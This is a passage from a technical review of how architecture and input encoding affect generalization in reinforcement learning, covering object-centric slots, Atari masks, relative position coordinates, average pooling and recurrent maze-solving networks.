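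Whether a representation helps also depends on the policy network that uses it, so a representation can look useless because it is paired with the wrong network. Yoon and colleagues replaced the transformer in the SLATE agent with a perceptron, and the agent's success rate fell from 98% to 24% on the odd-one-out task and from 79% to 3% on the pushing task. With the true object list, however, the perceptron did better on the pushing task, succeeding 80% of the time compared with 3% for the transformer.

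### Masking everything except the objects in Atari

A simpler approach is to keep an ordinary convolutional network and remove everything but the objects from its input. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff et al., 2025) tests this method, called OCCAM, on twelve Atari games. OCCAM's object masks black out the background and leave the objects unchanged. Its binary masks replace each object with a white box, and its planes put each type of object in a separate black-and-white image.

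Planes are a form of an older idea, object channels. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) added one channel per detected object to the screen's red, green and blue channels. *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2026) studies object channels as a general way to stop agents from relying on visual shortcuts.

In the OCCAM experiments, agents with masks coped well with changes to a game's colours but not with changes to its rules, such as cars moving differently in *Freeway*. An agent that has learned to time its crossing to a particular pattern of traffic struggles when that pattern changes, however clearly it sees the cars.

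In *Pong*, masks can discourage a shortcut. The opponent's paddle usually follows the ball, so an agent can play well by watching the paddle instead. The researchers tested for this in one version where the opponent stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent, and another where the opponent is invisible. Scores range from −21 to 21.

| Input | Standard game | Opponent stops | Opponent invisible |
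|---|---|---|---|
| Grey pixels | 21 | −4.4 | not reported |
| Object masks | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Binary masks | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| Planes | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| List of object properties | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

All the agents had perfect scores in the standard game, so the differences don't come from a poorly learned task. The agent that did worst had arguably the most object-centric input, a list of object properties. The list gave the positions of the ball and both paddles as numbers, with nothing to favour one over another. Blüml and colleagues attribute the better results to masks combined with the convolutional network's bias towards nearby features, since the ball is next to the agent's paddle when it bounces. That is plausible, but there were only three training runs, and the interval for binary masks when the opponent stops is wide, from −2 to 20.

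Masks can hide important information, as in *Riverraid*, where they remove the river. Agents with masks still scored about 8,000 in the standard game, slightly more than the agent with pixels. Apparently they had learned the river's course by playing. When the researchers changed the river's layout, the agent with pixels still scored 6,689, while those with masks scored between 2,705 and 2,932. The choice of what counts as an object is therefore part of the bias, and a choice that does no harm in training can hurt performance when the environment changes.

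These experiments are better evidence about input encoding than about architecture, because the masked agents use the same kind of convolutional network as the pixel-based agent. The objects also come from software written for Atari games, so the results don't show whether an agent could find them by itself.

### Robot arms under new lighting, textures and clutter

Robotic manipulation is a harder test because the robot has to find objects in camera images. Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2025), in *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?*, trained policies for a simulated arm on 2,000 expert demonstrations per task. They compared a slot model called SAVi with two encoders that describe the whole image in one vector: R3M, which comes from robot learning research, and DINO, a general vision model.

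R3M was better than SAVi at pushing a red cube to a target, succeeding 88% of the time against 69%. When the other objects had new colours, R3M fell to 26% and SAVi to 55%. New background colours lowered R3M's success rate by 18 points and SAVi's by 9, but R3M remained ahead (70% against 60%). It was also ahead with new object sizes (76% against 56%), where both rates fell by about the same amount. On a second task, picking up the cube and holding it at a set position, SAVi succeeded 56% of the time and between 44% and 51% under the three changes. The other two policies never succeeded at this task. No policy managed the third task, placing the cube in a bin.

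Besides its slots, SAVi had the advantage of having been trained on images of these same tasks, unlike the other encoders. But it was also at a disadvantage to R3M, which was about 25 times larger.

A larger study, *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (Chapin, Machado and colleagues, 2026), makes a closer comparison by testing policies with and without a slot layer added to DINOv2, a vision network that produces a vector for each image patch. It also tests other encoders, including Theia, which combines several vision models, and ResNet-50, a convolutional network. All the encoders stay frozen while the policies learn from demonstrations. The table gives success rates under changed conditions in simulation and on a real robot arm.

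| Encoder | Simulated, clutter | Simulated, textures | Simulated, lighting | Real, clutter | Real, textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 39% | 27% | 52% | 6% | 8% |
| Theia | 65% | 28% | 48% | 6% | 8% |
| ResNet-50 | 4% | 0% | 22% | 15% | 10% |
| DINOv2 with slots | 21% | 48% | 71% | 27% | 29% |
| DINOv2 with slots, trained on robot videos | 46% | 36% | 65% | 37% | 44% |

In simulation, adding slots to DINOv2 raised success by about 20 percentage points under new textures and new lighting, but lowered it by 18 points in clutter. On the real robot, slots helped in both conditions. Each real-robot figure comes from 48 trials, so 27% against 6% is about 13 successes against 3, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. In familiar conditions, ResNet-50 did about as well on the real robot as the best slot model, but it lost most of its performance when conditions changed.

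The comparison still doesn't fully isolate the effect of the slots. The slot layer was trained separately on photographs and had an extra component that passes information from one video frame to the next. Training on robot videos also made a considerable difference, even with the same architecture.

More specifically, the failures in clutter come from objects sharing slots. Chapin and colleagues looked at which parts of the image each slot covered, and found that features of the added objects leaked into the slots for the gripper and the target. The model had ten slots, so when a scene contained too many objects, some had to share. They then varied the number of slots, training a new policy each time. Success in clutter rose from 34% with 4 slots to 46% with 10 and 60% with 20. But success in familiar scenes fell from 76% with 10 slots to about 61% with 20, perhaps because the extra slots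 split single objects into parts.

With more slots, the policy did almost as well in cluttered scenes as in familiar ones, but partly because it did worse in familiar ones. Even with 20 slots, its success rate in cluttered scenes was slightly below that of Theia, which has no slots. Chapin and colleagues suggest that Theia may benefit from training that links images to text, which could help a policy ignore irrelevant patches.

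They also tried an encoder that finds objects with a separate segmentation model, and it failed to learn the tasks. However, they did not give it the objects' positions, so the failure is weak evidence about segmentation itself. How positions are represented can matter a great deal, and *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes using relative positions instead of absolute ones.

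### New combinations of properties

Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, tested whether slots help with new combinations of properties, such as the blue cube, which none of the experiments above did. They used questions about computer-generated images from three datasets. In CLEVRTex, every object has a shape, a size and a material, which gives 192 possible objects. They kept 20% of these for testing and trained on 80%, 40% or 20% of the total, which they call the easy, medium and hard settings. The other two datasets, Super-CLEVR and MOVi-C, follow the same plan, with smaller percentages for Super-CLEVR.

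DINOv2 describes an image with 256 patch vectors, and a second version compresses these into 7 slots. A transformer with two or five layers answered the questions from either the patches or the slots. The table gives accuracy on the unseen combinations, first with patches and then with slots.

| Images | Transformer | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex | 2 layers | 69.5 / 76.5 | 58.8 / 71.1 | 50.0 / 55.6 |
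| CLEVRTex | 5 layers | 85.4 / 82.5 | 70.3 / 73.3 | 55.4 / 55.5 |
| Super-CLEVR | 2 layers | 60.9 / 60.6 | 57.0 / 58.6 | 49.7 / 50.9 |
| Super-CLEVR | 5 layers | 68.1 / 64.6 | 63.0 / 60.8 | 51.7 / 52.1 |
| MOVi-C | 2 layers | 57.5 / 58.5 | 53.6 / 54.7 | 51.4 / 53.0 |
| MOVi-C | 5 layers | 60.0 / 59.2 | 56.0 / 55.6 | 54.0 / 54.0 |

With the smaller transformer, slots did better in eight of nine cases, by as much as 12.3 points. With the larger one, patches did better in all three easy settings, and slots led by at most 0.4 points in the hard settings. The advantage of slots in harder settings therefore depends largely on the size of the network that uses them.

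Patches also need more computation, because the transformer has to process many more vectors. In the easy Super-CLEVR setting, DINOv2 needed 1.5 times as much computation to match the best result with slots, and three times as much to finish 3.5 points ahead. Limited data also favoured slots. In the easy MOVi-C setting, patches matched slots only when the model used the larger transformer and all 40,000 training images. The variety of the images mattered more than their number. Nearly all the models did at least as well with 16,384 images from the easy setting as with all 40,000 from the medium one.

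Having fewer vectors does not explain the benefit on its own. Compressing the 256 patches into 7 vectors with an ordinary attention layer usually gave lower accuracy than using all the patches. This control is imperfect, though, because the slot layer was pretrained on the images, whereas the ordinary layer was trained only alongside the transformer as it learned to answer questions.

In another control, Kapl and colleagues simulated perfect perception by giving the transformer the true properties of every object. On CLEVRTex, the transformer reached almost 100% in the easy setting but struggled to reach 80% in the hard one. Better slots alone could not have solved the problem, because even knowing every object's properties doesn't ensure that a network will handle new combinations of them correctly.

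These results all come from question answering, where the network picks one of at most 106 labels. A robot needs more precise positions than most of those answers require, and its mistakes change what it sees next. The results are good evidence of what information a transformer can extract from slots, but only indirect evidence of how an agent would act.

### Does better segmentation make slots more useful?

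Researchers have usually judged slot models by how well the slots match the outlines of objects. *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2026) tested whether this predicts how useful the slots are by connecting several slot models to language models and asking questions about photographs. FT-DINOSAUR matched outlines best, with an overlap score of 34.5% compared with 27.3% for DINOSAURv2, but DINOSAURv2 answered more questions correctly on a standard test (63.8% against 61.0%). Across the four models compared, the rank correlation between outline quality and accuracy was −0.2.

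Four models are too few to estimate a correlation, and FT-DINOSAUR also differs from the others because its training adjusted the underlying vision network, which may have made that network less general. Still, Yoon and colleagues found a similar pattern on a simulated robot task. The agent that used SLATE did better than one with the true object list, even though SLATE divided the scene badly, sometimes splitting objects between slots.

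A correct answer also doesn't show that the network used the right object. Singh and colleagues developed a score that credits a correct answer only in proportion to how well the most influential slots cover the relevant objects. DINOSAURv2 answered 66.3% of the questions in this test correctly but scored 11.9%. Some of that gap comes from imprecise outlines, and measurements of a slot's influence are uncertain. Still, the gap suggests that information about an object is often spread over several slots.

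Singh and colleagues' results on new combinations seem to contradict those of Kapl and colleagues. When models had to choose between a correct caption and an altered one, for example with two attributes swapped, DINOv2 without slots scored 88.1% and the best slot model 83.2%. The experimental conditions may partly explain the disagreement. Singh and colleagues used language models with 3 or 7 billion parameters and over a million training examples, and Kapl and colleagues had also found that patches do relatively well when data and computation are plentiful.

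### Objects, parts and perfect lists

A flat set of slots doesn't represent the fact that objects have parts. An agent opening a drawer needs to find the handle, while one moving the whole cabinet may do better to treat it as a single object. In *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) built two models with slots for both objects and parts. One finds objects first and then looks for parts within each, and the other finds parts and groups them into objects.

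The first model located only 2.2% of the parts that people had marked in a set of photographs, and the second located 1.7%. When a model located both a part and the object it belonged to, it connected the two correctly at least 96% of the time, but these cases covered less than 1% of all the marked parts. Part slots from the first model were still of some use for answering questions. Their accuracy was 48.6%, higher than the 47.5% for seven ordinary slots but lower than the 49.3% for the original DINOv2 patches.

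Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues argue that reconstruction cannot determine the right level of detail. A model can treat a chair as one object, or as a back, a seat and legs, and reconstruct the image either way. They suggest that video, language or feedback from a task could provide the missing information. An agent has an advantage because it can push something and see what moves with it.

Many studies of agents avoid these problems by taking the objects from the simulator. Zhou and colleagues' cube-pushing experiments did this, as did the Atari experiments with masks. Such studies can show what a policy does with a good description of the objects, but they can't reveal failures such as slots merging in clutter. There is some evidence that the benefits remain without object information from the simulator. Kapl and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Haramati and others in which a robot agent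 that learned from pixels could arrange more objects than it had trained with.

A perfect object list also doesn't always give the best performance. In *Pong*, the agent with the object list relied entirely on the shortcut, and in the odd-one-out task, agents given an index number for each shape handled new shapes worse than agents given slots. To measure how much imperfect perception lowers performance, researchers have to compare agents that use slots with agents that use true object lists on the same task. In Yoon and colleagues' simple two-dimensional scenes, the loss was close to zero for familiar objects. Neither of the two robot studies included a policy given the true object positions, so it isn't clear how much of their failure rate comes from the slots and how much from the policies.

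## Does it matter how positions are encoded?

How positions are encoded can matter more than which network receives them. Agents usually receive an object's position as coordinates measured from a corner of the screen, but most decisions depend on where the object is relative to something else, such as the agent itself. Agents that receive relative positions have done better in Atari games, a table-football simulator and a test on a real robot, though the benefit depends heavily on the reference point.

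### Learning the same lesson in every cell

Charniak (2020), in *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes*, trained policies in an empty, walled room of 7 by 7 cells, where the agent had 100 moves to reach a star. The policy was a single layer of weights connecting the contents of the 49 cells to the four moves. After training on 16 pairs of start and star positions, it reached the star in 28% of tests with the star in a new cell. When Charniak redrew the grid so that the agent was always at its centre, success rose to 90%.

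The centred policy generalized better, despite having about two and a half times as many weights, because what it learned in one row applied to every row. If the cells of the uncentred grid are numbered from 0 to 48, row by row, an agent that learns in cell 15 not to walk into the wall on its left changes the weights attached to cell 15. This barely changes the weights attached to cell 29, two rows down, where the agent has the same wall on its left. The centred grid has 121 cells, with the agent always in cell 60 and a wall to its left always in cell 59, so the agent uses the same weights for that wall in every row. Building in rotations and reflections as well raised the success rate after a single training example from 35% to 89%.

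*Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Ye, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) found that the best image transformation depends on the game. Centring the image on the player's avatar raised the win rate on new levels of Solarfox, a diamond-collecting game, from 49% to 86%, but in Zelda only from 0.4% to 1.0%. Also cropping the image to the avatar's surroundings and rotating it so that the avatar always faced up raised the Zelda win rate to 22%.

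A simplified version of Zelda shows why centring may not be enough. The key and door were always to the left of the start in training and to the right in the tests. All the agents won nearly every training level, but those with centring alone won only 3.8% of the test levels, compared with 70.5% for those with rotation alone. Centring makes "left" look the same everywhere in the room, but doesn't relate left to right. Ye and colleagues also had to replace the avatar with a plain square, because agents were using its rotated pixels to work out which way the original screen faced. *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent* (2019) reports that an agent-centred view also improved generalization in a grid world.

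### Measuring from an anchor

*Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* applies this idea to lists of objects. The designer chooses one object as the anchor, usually the player, and the agent receives every object's position and velocity as measured from it. Let $p_i$ and $v_i$ be the position and velocity of object $i$, $p_a$ and $v_a$ those of the anchor, and $Q$ the rotation matrix that describes which way the anchor faces. The new coordinates are

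$$\tilde{p}_i = Q^{T}(p_i - p_a), \qquad \tilde{v}_i = Q^{T}(v_i - v_a)$$

The paper calls these coordinates ORCA, and a transformer that uses them ORBiT. In the Atari games, the anchor has no meaningful orientation, so the coordinates use only the subtraction, without $Q$.

Suppose the player in *Asterix* is at (3, 4), with a cauldron to collect at (8, 4) and an enemy at (1, 6). The whole scene then shifts 10 units right and 2 up.

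| Object | Position | Relative to player | Position after shift | Relative to player after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player | (3, 4) | (0, 0) | (13, 6) | (0, 0) |
| Cauldron | (8, 4) | (5, 0) | (18, 6) | (5, 0) |
| Enemy | (1, 6) | (−2, 2) | (11, 8) | (−2, 2) |

Every absolute position has changed, but the relative ones are the same. For any shift $b$,

$$(p_i + b) - (p_a + b) = p_i - p_a$$

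and a constant shift doesn't affect velocities. If the scene also turns by a rotation $G$, the anchor's orientation becomes $GQ$, and the new coordinates are $(GQ)^{T}G(p_i - p_a) = Q^{T}(p_i - p_a)$, as before. The network therefore receives an identical input and must give an identical output, whatever its weights.

The subtraction preserves the distances between objects, because the difference between two relative positions is the displacement from one object to the other. It removes the anchor's absolute position. If the list includes an object that never moves, the agent can still work out its own location from that object's relative position.

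### Encoding and architecture in thirteen Atari games

The main experiment tested each of two encodings with two networks, a perceptron and a transformer without position codes. Each agent trained for 10 million steps per game, with five seeds. A score of 0 corresponds to random play and 1 to human play. The table gives the average of the middle half of the runs.

| Network | Absolute positions | Relative positions | Gain |
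|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| Transformer | 0.54 | 1.10 | 0.56 |

A convolutional network that received pixels scored 0.69, more than either network with absolute positions.

Relative positions added about 0.36 on average across the two networks. The transformer added about 0.13 on average across the two encodings, but this average combines a loss of 0.08 with absolute positions and a gain of 0.33 with relative ones. The interaction, which is the difference between the two gains in the table, is 0.41, larger than either average effect, so the transformer's benefit depends on the encoding.

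The transformer alone didn't help, plausibly because it makes subtraction harder to learn. A perceptron receives all the coordinates at once, so a single unit can compute the cauldron's distance from the player with weights of 1 and −1. The transformer first processes each object separately, so attention has to pick out the player and copy its position into the cauldron's description before a later layer can subtract. Relative coordinates supply the result in advance, much as a built-in minimum did for shortest paths. The transformer may also have been at a disadvantage because the researchers used standard training settings without tuning them.

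The scores for individual games support relative positions more strongly than they support the transformer. Relative positions raised the transformer's average score in 11 of the 13 games. But with relative positions, the perceptron had the higher average in eight games and the transformer in only four. The transformer's overall lead comes from a few games, above all *Asterix*, where it scored 213,542 and the perceptron 1,265. Part of the interaction between architecture and encoding also comes from games where the transformer did poorly without relative positions. In *Boxing*, they raised its score from −11 to 90, but the perceptron already scored 93 without them.

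Relative positions lowered the transformer's average in two games, *Kangaroo* and *Pong*. In *Kangaroo*, the higher average with absolute positions came from one exceptional run. In *Pong*, the score fell from 18 to 13, possibly because the agent needed to know where its paddle was on the screen.

### Shifted, shuffled and modified games

The researchers then changed the games without retraining the agents. In one test they shifted the whole scene, and in another they listed the objects in a different order. A third test used modified games from HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 game variations made by changing values in the console's memory. The table shows how much of its score each agent lost. The scene-shift and HackAtari tests each covered ten of the games.

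| Agent | Shifted scene | Shuffled list | Modified games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, absolute | 44% | 85–93% | 62% |
| Transformer, absolute | 50% | about 0% | 30% |
| Perceptron, relative | 5% | 85–93% | 7% |
| Transformer, relative | about 1% | about 0% | 4% |
| Convolutional network, pixels | 88% | not applicable | 7% |

Relative coordinates protect against shifts. The inputs are identical after a shift, so the small losses in those rows are chance variation between episodes. The transformer is protected against shuffling because its output does not depend on the order of the list. Each property protects against only one kind of change, so a perceptron with relative coordinates still fails when the list is reordered, and a transformer with absolute coordinates still fails when the scene moves.

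No such guarantee covers the modified games, because most of the changes aren't shifts. In a version of *Pong* where the opponent is invisible, the perceptron's score fell from 18 to −19 with absolute positions but stayed at 18 with relative ones. An agent that receives the ball's distance from its paddle may rely less on the opponent as a cue, but the experiment didn't test this. In a version of *Freeway* where the cars stand still, the perceptron's score fell from 31 to 0 with absolute positions but stayed at 32 with relative ones. Relative positions didn't help with a new maze in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the perceptron's score fell from 3,643 to 241 and the transformer's from 2,449 to 214.

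These ten modifications were also fairly mild, since the pixel-based agent lost only 7%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) introduced HackAtari and tested agents on different modifications, chosen mostly to make the games easier. In a study with 128 people, average scores rose in 13 of 15 modified games, but an agent with the Impala network, a deeper convolutional network, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15. Agents with object-based inputs coped with new colours but did much worse after most changes to the gameplay. The 4% loss with relative positions is therefore good evidence that they work better than absolute positions, but weak evidence that the agent can handle modified games in general.

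### Invariance is not enough

If protection against shifts explained all the benefit, any anchor in the scene would help equally. The researchers tested this in Tag, a simulated square arena where the player has to catch a moving target. The arena contains two fixed landmarks and five distractors, which move like the target but have a different type label. The agents trained for 3 million steps, and the table gives the number of catches in 500 steps.

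| Positions measured from | Transformer | Perceptron |
|---|---|---|
| Corner of the arena (absolute) | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| Player | 22.4 | 21.6 |
| Target | 20.7 | 10.3 |
| Distractor | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Fixed landmark | 1.4 | 5.4 |

Measuring positions from a landmark did no better than using absolute coordinates, because the arena never moves and the two encodings therefore differ only by a constant shift and rotation. If the whole arena moved, landmark included, measuring from the landmark would protect against that movement just as well as measuring from the player.

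The place in the arena where the player and the target meet does vary in training. If the target is 3 units straight ahead of the player, its coordinates relative to the player are the same near a wall or in the middle of the arena. Its coordinates relative to a landmark are different in each place, so the agent has to learn the same response again. The player also steers relative to its own heading, so the direction of the target in the player's frame almost directly gives the right action. Coordinates measured from a distractor also stay the same when all the objects shift together, but the distractor's irrelevant movements change every other object's coordinates.

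When positions were encoded relative to the player, the perceptron did nearly as well as the transformer, so the encoding accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The transformer could also handle more objects than it saw in training, while the perceptron could take only a fixed number. After training with five distractors, the transformer made 21.9 catches with no distractors and 22.5 with ten.

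This is a fairly easy case of size extrapolation. The total rises only from 9 objects to 14, and the agent can use the labels to ignore every distractor. If the target's attention score were 5 higher than each of the others, its attention weight would fall from 0.95 to 0.92.

The same approach worked in a table football simulator, with the ball as the anchor because the agent controls eleven figures. The transformer with relative positions conceded 73 of 50,000 goals against the transformer with absolute positions, and 330 of 50,000 against a perceptron that received joint positions and the ball's location. The transformer with absolute positions scored just 3,895 of 50,000 goals against the same perceptron. The experiment didn't include a perceptron with relative positions, so it doesn't show whether the transformer was necessary.

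In all of these experiments, the designer chose the anchor by hand and the software supplied the objects' exact positions. The comparison with pixels is uneven because the pixel-based agent had to find the objects itself. A real detector would also make mistakes, and an error in the anchor's position would shift the coordinates of every other object. The results in Tag suggest that choosing the wrong anchor can remove nearly all the benefit.

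A test on a real robot used a reference point that needs no detector. Alvarez, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *When Absolute State Fails*, trained policies on 2,500 human demonstrations of a robot picking up fallen bottles and standing them on a shop shelf. The robot's arm moves along two rails, and its rail position at the start depends on which bottle it has to reach. One policy received absolute rail positions, and another received positions relative to the start of the episode:

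$$s'_t = s_t - s_0$$

Both policies encoded their actions the same way as their inputs. A third policy received no rail position, and its actions were relative to the current position. The researchers scored each attempt from 0 to 4 by how many stages of the task the robot completed.

| Rail position | Familiar conditions | New positions and bottles |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Relative to the start of the episode | 3.30 | 2.94 |
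| None | 2.25 | 2.56 |

The zero is partly due to safety, as the researchers stopped that test when the robot began to move dangerously. The absolute policy also performed poorly in familiar conditions, so its failure in new ones isn't purely a failure to generalize. Even with the best encoding, full success fell from 50% of attempts in familiar conditions to 25% in new ones.

### Averaging instead of flattening

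An agent that receives pixels has no coordinates to subtract, but a small change to its network can make it less sensitive to position. The convolutional layers of the standard Impala network apply the same weights everywhere in the image, but the network then flattens the final grid of features into one list, and the next layer has a separate weight for every feature in every cell. That layer therefore applies different weights to a fish in the top left corner of the screen than to an identical fish in the bottom right.

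Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025), in *Impoola*, replaced the flattening with an average. If $F_{ijc}$ is the value of feature $c$ in row $i$ and column $j$ of a grid with $H$ rows and $W$ columns, the next layer receives

$$g_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} F_{ijc}$$

In a network of twice the standard width, the grid has 8 by 8 cells with 64 features each. Flattening it produces 4,096 numbers, and the next layer has about 1.05 million weights, or 73% of the network's total. Averaging over the cells produces 64 numbers, so that layer needs only 16,640.

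The average discards the grid position of every feature, but the agent can still tell whether a fish is to its left or right because the convolutional layers combine information from a wide area before the averaging. Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* that each final cell can draw on a region 141 pixels wide, more than twice the width of a standard Procgen image. A feature can therefore represent "a large fish just left of the player", and the average preserves that information wherever the pair is in the image.

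On unseen Procgen levels, the largest network with averaging scored 17% higher than Impala and had 35% fewer weights. At double width and on the easier setting, the two networks scored similarly on the training levels but were further apart on new ones, so much of the advantage was in generalization. To measure sensitivity to position, the researchers moved all the fish in images from the game Bigfish together by up to 8 pixels. Impala's action probabilities changed substantially, while those of the network with averaging changed much less. The invariance is only approximate, because convolutional layers can detect the edges of the image and learn absolute positions from them.

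The gains were largest in games where the screen doesn't follow the agent. In CoinRun and Ninja, where it does, flattening did better early in training. This makes sense because, when the screen is centred on the agent, an object's place in the image is already its position relative to the agent, as in Charniak's grid. On harder levels with longer training, however, averaging finished ahead.

Reduced sensitivity to position may not be the only reason averaging helps. Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the benefit to a smaller and better-structured connection between the convolutional layers and the rest of the network. They found that removing 90% of the weights in that connection also improved Atari scores. Such a network still has separate weights for different places, so tolerance to shifts is unlikely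 to explain the improvement. The size of the connection also matters at higher image resolutions, where flattening needs more weights. In the 2026 experiments, Trumpp and colleagues compared each network at its best resolution and width, and averaging performed 28% better.

But size isn't a complete explanation either. Taking the maximum of each feature instead of the average gives a connection of the same size, but Sokar and Castro found that it did worse in Atari. In the Bigfish test, the network that used the maximum was also more sensitive to shifts than the one that used the average.

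## Do networks that repeat a computation solve larger puzzles?

Networks that repeat one computation can solve much larger puzzles than those they trained on, as long as the puzzles differ only in size. One network trained on 9-by-9-pixel mazes solved every test maze up to 99 by 99, but it failed on small mazes with loops. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, a recurrent agent's plans also extend to larger levels, though they fade over long distances.

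### One block, applied many times

A network with a fixed number of layers can perform only a fixed number of steps in sequence. This is a problem in a maze, where the correct turn near the start can depend on a wall hundreds of cells away. With 3-by-3 kernels, 30 convolutional layers cannot carry information between cells more than 30 apart.

Weight-tied recurrence removes this limit by applying the same block of layers as many times as the puzzle needs. If $d$ is the puzzle and $u_j$ is the network's state after $j$ applications of the block $T$, then

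$$u_j = T(u_{j-1}, d) \quad \text{for } j = 1, \dots, K$$

and a final set of layers $P$ reads the answer from $u_K$. The block's weights are the same every time, so a user can increase $K$ after training without adding any. An LSTM that reads a sentence receives a new word at each step, so the length of the input fixes the number of steps. Here the input stays the same, and the extra steps only provide more computation.

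Larger puzzles can require more than extra computation. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) distinguishes harder puzzles of a fixed size, where a solver only needs more rounds, from larger inputs, where the repeated block must also work the same way at the new size. *Metriplector* (2026) illustrates the second requirement with two versions of a network that trained on 15-by-15 mazes and marked the path perfectly at that size. On 39-by-39 mazes, one version scored 0.43 out of 1, while the other, which rescales one of its coefficients to suit the grid size, scored between 0.95 and 0.99.

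### From 9 by 9 to 201 by 201

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at each iteration, and feed-forward networks of the same depth, in which every layer has its own weights. The networks trained on 50,000 9-by-9 mazes and were tested on 13-by-13 mazes. They received an image of each maze and had to mark the path from start to target, with every pixel correct. At 44 layers, the recurrent network solved 29.7% of the larger mazes and the feed-forward network 22.5%, so sharing weights helped somewhat even without extra computation. Extra computation helped more, as recurrent networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes with 20 iterations and more than 70% with 25.

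After too many iterations, these networks' accuracy collapsed, a problem that Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) call overthinking in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*. The networks received the maze only at the start, so any damage to the state could destroy their record of it. Bansal and colleagues therefore supplied the maze again at every iteration. They call this method recall, and it is why $d$ appears in the formula above.

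They also added a second training loss. They ran the network for a random number of iterations, treated the result as a new starting point, and trained the network to reach the solution from there after another random number of iterations. The network therefore can't rely on a fixed schedule, such as a special operation at the fifth iteration, and has to make progress from whatever state it is in.

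After training on 9-by-9 mazes with at most 30 iterations, networks with both recall and the modified loss solved 97% of 59-by-59 mazes on average. Networks with recall but the ordinary loss solved 83%, and those without recall failed. On 201-by-201 mazes, the networks with both solved 74 of 100, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel. Bansal and colleagues also show solved 801-by-801 mazes, which took 20,000 iterations.

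Recall also lets the network recover from a damaged state. The researchers ran the network for 50 iterations on one maze, then replaced its state with one from a different maze. The network went back to solving the maze in its input. It also recovered when they set the whole state to zero. This ability to recover makes the network much less vulnerable to the error that builds up when a network passes real numbers from one iteration to the next.

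These results depended on the training loss as well as the architecture. When Bansal and colleagues trained the networks with a different loss, which penalized slow solutions, the networks solved over 99% of the training mazes and 93.8% of 33-by-33 mazes, but none of the 59-by-59 mazes. Testing only up to 33 by 33 would have missed this failure.

### Changing the maze instead of its size

All these mazes came from one generator, which never made loops and always put the start at a dead end. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, changed both properties and tested two published networks without retraining them. DT-Net is the best maze network from Bansal and colleagues. PI-Net is an implicit network, which means that its answer comes from a state $u_\star$ that the block leaves unchanged:

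$$u_\star = T(u_\star, d)$$

A solver applies the block repeatedly until the state settles. Both networks have 0.78 million weights and trained on the same 9-by-9 mazes.

Knutson and colleagues first confirmed the results on maze size, using 100 mazes at each of ten sizes from 9 by 9 to 99 by 99. With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved all of them. PI-Net was nearly perfect on the smaller mazes but got worse beyond 59 by 59, and it did no better with 3,000 iterations than with 1,000.

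When the start cell could have more than one neighbour, DT-Net's accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes fell from 1.00 to 0.72 and PI-Net's from 1.00 to 0.94. Accuracy was lower the more neighbours the start cell had, but the failure rate stayed about the same as the mazes grew. DT-Net had performed better than PI-Net on larger mazes, but it lost more accuracy from this seemingly trivial change.

Loops were more damaging. DT-Net's accuracy dropped rapidly as the researchers removed walls to create loops, and running it for more than 30 iterations did not change its answers.

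### Dead-end filling by hand

A simple method called dead-end filling explains most of this behaviour. It fills in every open cell that has at most one open neighbour, except the start and the target, and repeats this until nothing changes. The cells that remain open are the answer.

The example maze has nine cells in three rows, ABC, DEF and GHI, with the start at A and the target at I. The open passages are A–D, D–E, E–F, F–I, E–B, B–C, D–G and G–H. The table shows what the method does in this maze and in the same maze with an added passage between C and F.

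| Round | Cells filled, no loop | Cells filled, C–F open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, H | H |
| 2 | B, G | G |
| 3 | none | none |
| Cells left open | A, D, E, F, I | A, B, C, D, E, F, I |

Without the loop, C and H are dead ends. Filling them turns B and G into dead ends, and filling those leaves only the path A–D–E–F–I.

The extra passage creates the loop E–B–C–F. Each cell in the loop has two open neighbours within it, so the method never fills any of them. The answer contains both the direct step from E to F and the detour through B and C, so it is not a single path. Further rounds cannot help because no cells are left to fill.

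Dead-end filling suits a repeated convolutional block well because it applies the same rule to every cell in every round, and the rule depends only on the cell and its immediate neighbours. A larger maze has longer dead ends, which take more rounds to fill, but the rule doesn't change. A network that has learned the rule can therefore solve larger mazes by running for longer.

To test whether DT-Net had learned dead-end filling, Knutson and colleagues ran the network and the algorithm on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops. The two outputs matched on 98.8% of the mazes. These matches include mazes where dead-end filling gives the wrong answer, so they are much stronger evidence than high accuracy would be. PI-Net's outputs looked similar but often lacked stretches of the path, so they rarely matched the algorithm's exactly.

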